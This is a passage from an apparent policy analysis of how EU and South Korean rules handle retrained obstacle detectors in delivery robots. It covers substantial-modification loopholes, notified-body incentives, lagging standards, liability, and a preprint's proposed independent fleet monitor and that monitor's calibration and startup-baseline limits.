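The law's weak point is planned updates. A change counts as a substantial modification, which triggers a new assessment, only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, so a company that announces regular updates in advance seems to avoid this trigger. The original risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable changes over the machine's life, but nobody can foresee which people a detector will miss before it is trained.

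The maker will probably want the same software on old and new robots, in which case the notified body will see it when considering the addition to the certificate. The robot must also make it possible to trace, for five years, which safety software was uploaded to it. A national authority could use these records to find out which robots had the new detector when an accident happened.

The rule for the delivery company also has a gap. An unplanned change counts as substantial only if it creates or increases a risk and requires certain extra protection, such as a new protective device that alters the safety control system. If retraining made the company's detector worse and restoring the old software would fix it, a lawyer could argue that no extra protection was necessary and so the change was not substantial.

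In South Korea, whether a robot with a retrained detector needs a new test depends on what the ministry's notice counts as a change to a certified robot. If the certificate is tied to the software version, the robot has to stay off the pavement until the certifier accepts the new detector. If it is tied to the robot's model and hardware, the update could go out without a new test. A reasonable rule would require repeating the obstacle tests after every change to the detector, but not the weight and brake tests, because retraining cannot affect the robot's weight or brakes.

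A maker can avoid much of this in Europe by keeping machine learning out of the safety function. For example, the robot might use a camera and a trained model to choose its route, but a conventional laser scanner and a bumper to stop its wheels. The maker could then retrain the model every week without going back to the notified body. This is good engineering where the scanner can detect every hazard, but it is a drawback if a trained detector would protect people better and the maker leaves it out to save time and fees.

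### How well approval works

Templeton objects to fixed lists of tests because makers correct the problems the tests cover, and the tests then stop finding new ones. This applies to robots as much as to cars. EU machinery law partly avoids the problem, because its basic requirements are goals and the notified body can choose its own tests. But a machine that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers, so a busy assessor has little reason to look further. The audits for driverless vehicles go deeper, because assessors can question how the maker searched for hazards as well as repeat the maker's tests.

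Having the applicant pay is harder to defend, because the rules on staff pay do not stop a notified body from wanting repeat business. But a notified body must tell the others when it refuses a certificate, so a maker can't quietly take a rejected robot elsewhere. National authorities also monitor the notified bodies, which must carry liability insurance unless the state covers the risk. These checks don't stop a maker from choosing a lenient body. An authority could prevent this by assigning the assessor at random, and the maker could still pay the fee.

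Standards also lag behind the law. European standards bodies had to deliver a first package of drafts by 20 January 2026 for the Commission to review, according to Intertek (2026). In April, the Commission had not yet published its first decision accepting standards under the new regulation. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool industry, warned that standards on protecting control systems from tampering would not arrive until late 2026, only weeks before makers must comply.

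For Part A products, the lack of a standard is also a reason to have an outside assessor, who can judge a design that no standard covers yet, though with less to judge it by. Waiting until every standard is ready would mean robots continue to be sold under the older directive, which has no comparable rule for self-evolving safety components.

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that approval does not have to catch everything. After release, authorities can demand safety logs and source code and have a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled. Makers also face claims for damages. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. These powers work well after an injury but are less useful for near misses, because an authority will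 seldom ask for the logs of a robot it has no reason to suspect.

### A proposal to monitor robot fleets independently

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint posted on 14 August, proposes a way to collect evidence after release. It specifies an Independent Conformance Monitor, a component that produces evidence of how a robot behaved, and sets out eleven requirements, each with a check that an outside party can carry out. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and offers no empirical validation, so it does not show that such a monitor works.

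Its three technical limits are useful to know whether or not the proposal is adopted. One is that the monitor responds too slowly for any system that reacts to danger. It could show afterwards that a robot had exceeded its speed limit, but not replace the emergency stop.

Another is that calibration determines the smallest deviation the monitor can detect, and averaging more readings does not help. Suppose a speed sensor has a constant error b and a random scatter σ. The typical error of an average of n readings is

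√(b² + σ²/n)

With a bias b of 0.05 m/s and a random error σ of 0.2 m/s, a single reading is typically wrong by about 0.21 m/s. Averaging ten thousand readings reduces the error to about 0.05 m/s, the size of the bias, and more readings won't reduce it further. Even with millions of readings, a fleet operator who reports the average speed to three decimal places could have the second decimal place wrong.

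The preprint also warns that a monitor can disable one of its own checks if it sets its reference while the robot is starting up. For example, motors may draw an unusually high current in the first second. If the monitor records this as normal, it may never detect a jammed wheel later, and its log will show no fault. An assessor therefore has to cause a fault and confirm that the monitor records it.

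A monitor could narrow the gap in the delivery robot example if it had its own sensors and recorded people whom the robot failed to stop for. A monitor that received only the detector's output would miss the same nine wheelchair users as the detector. Who received the records would also matter. The machinery regulation already requires self-evolving machines to allow safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year, but only so that the maker can show compliance when a national authority asks.
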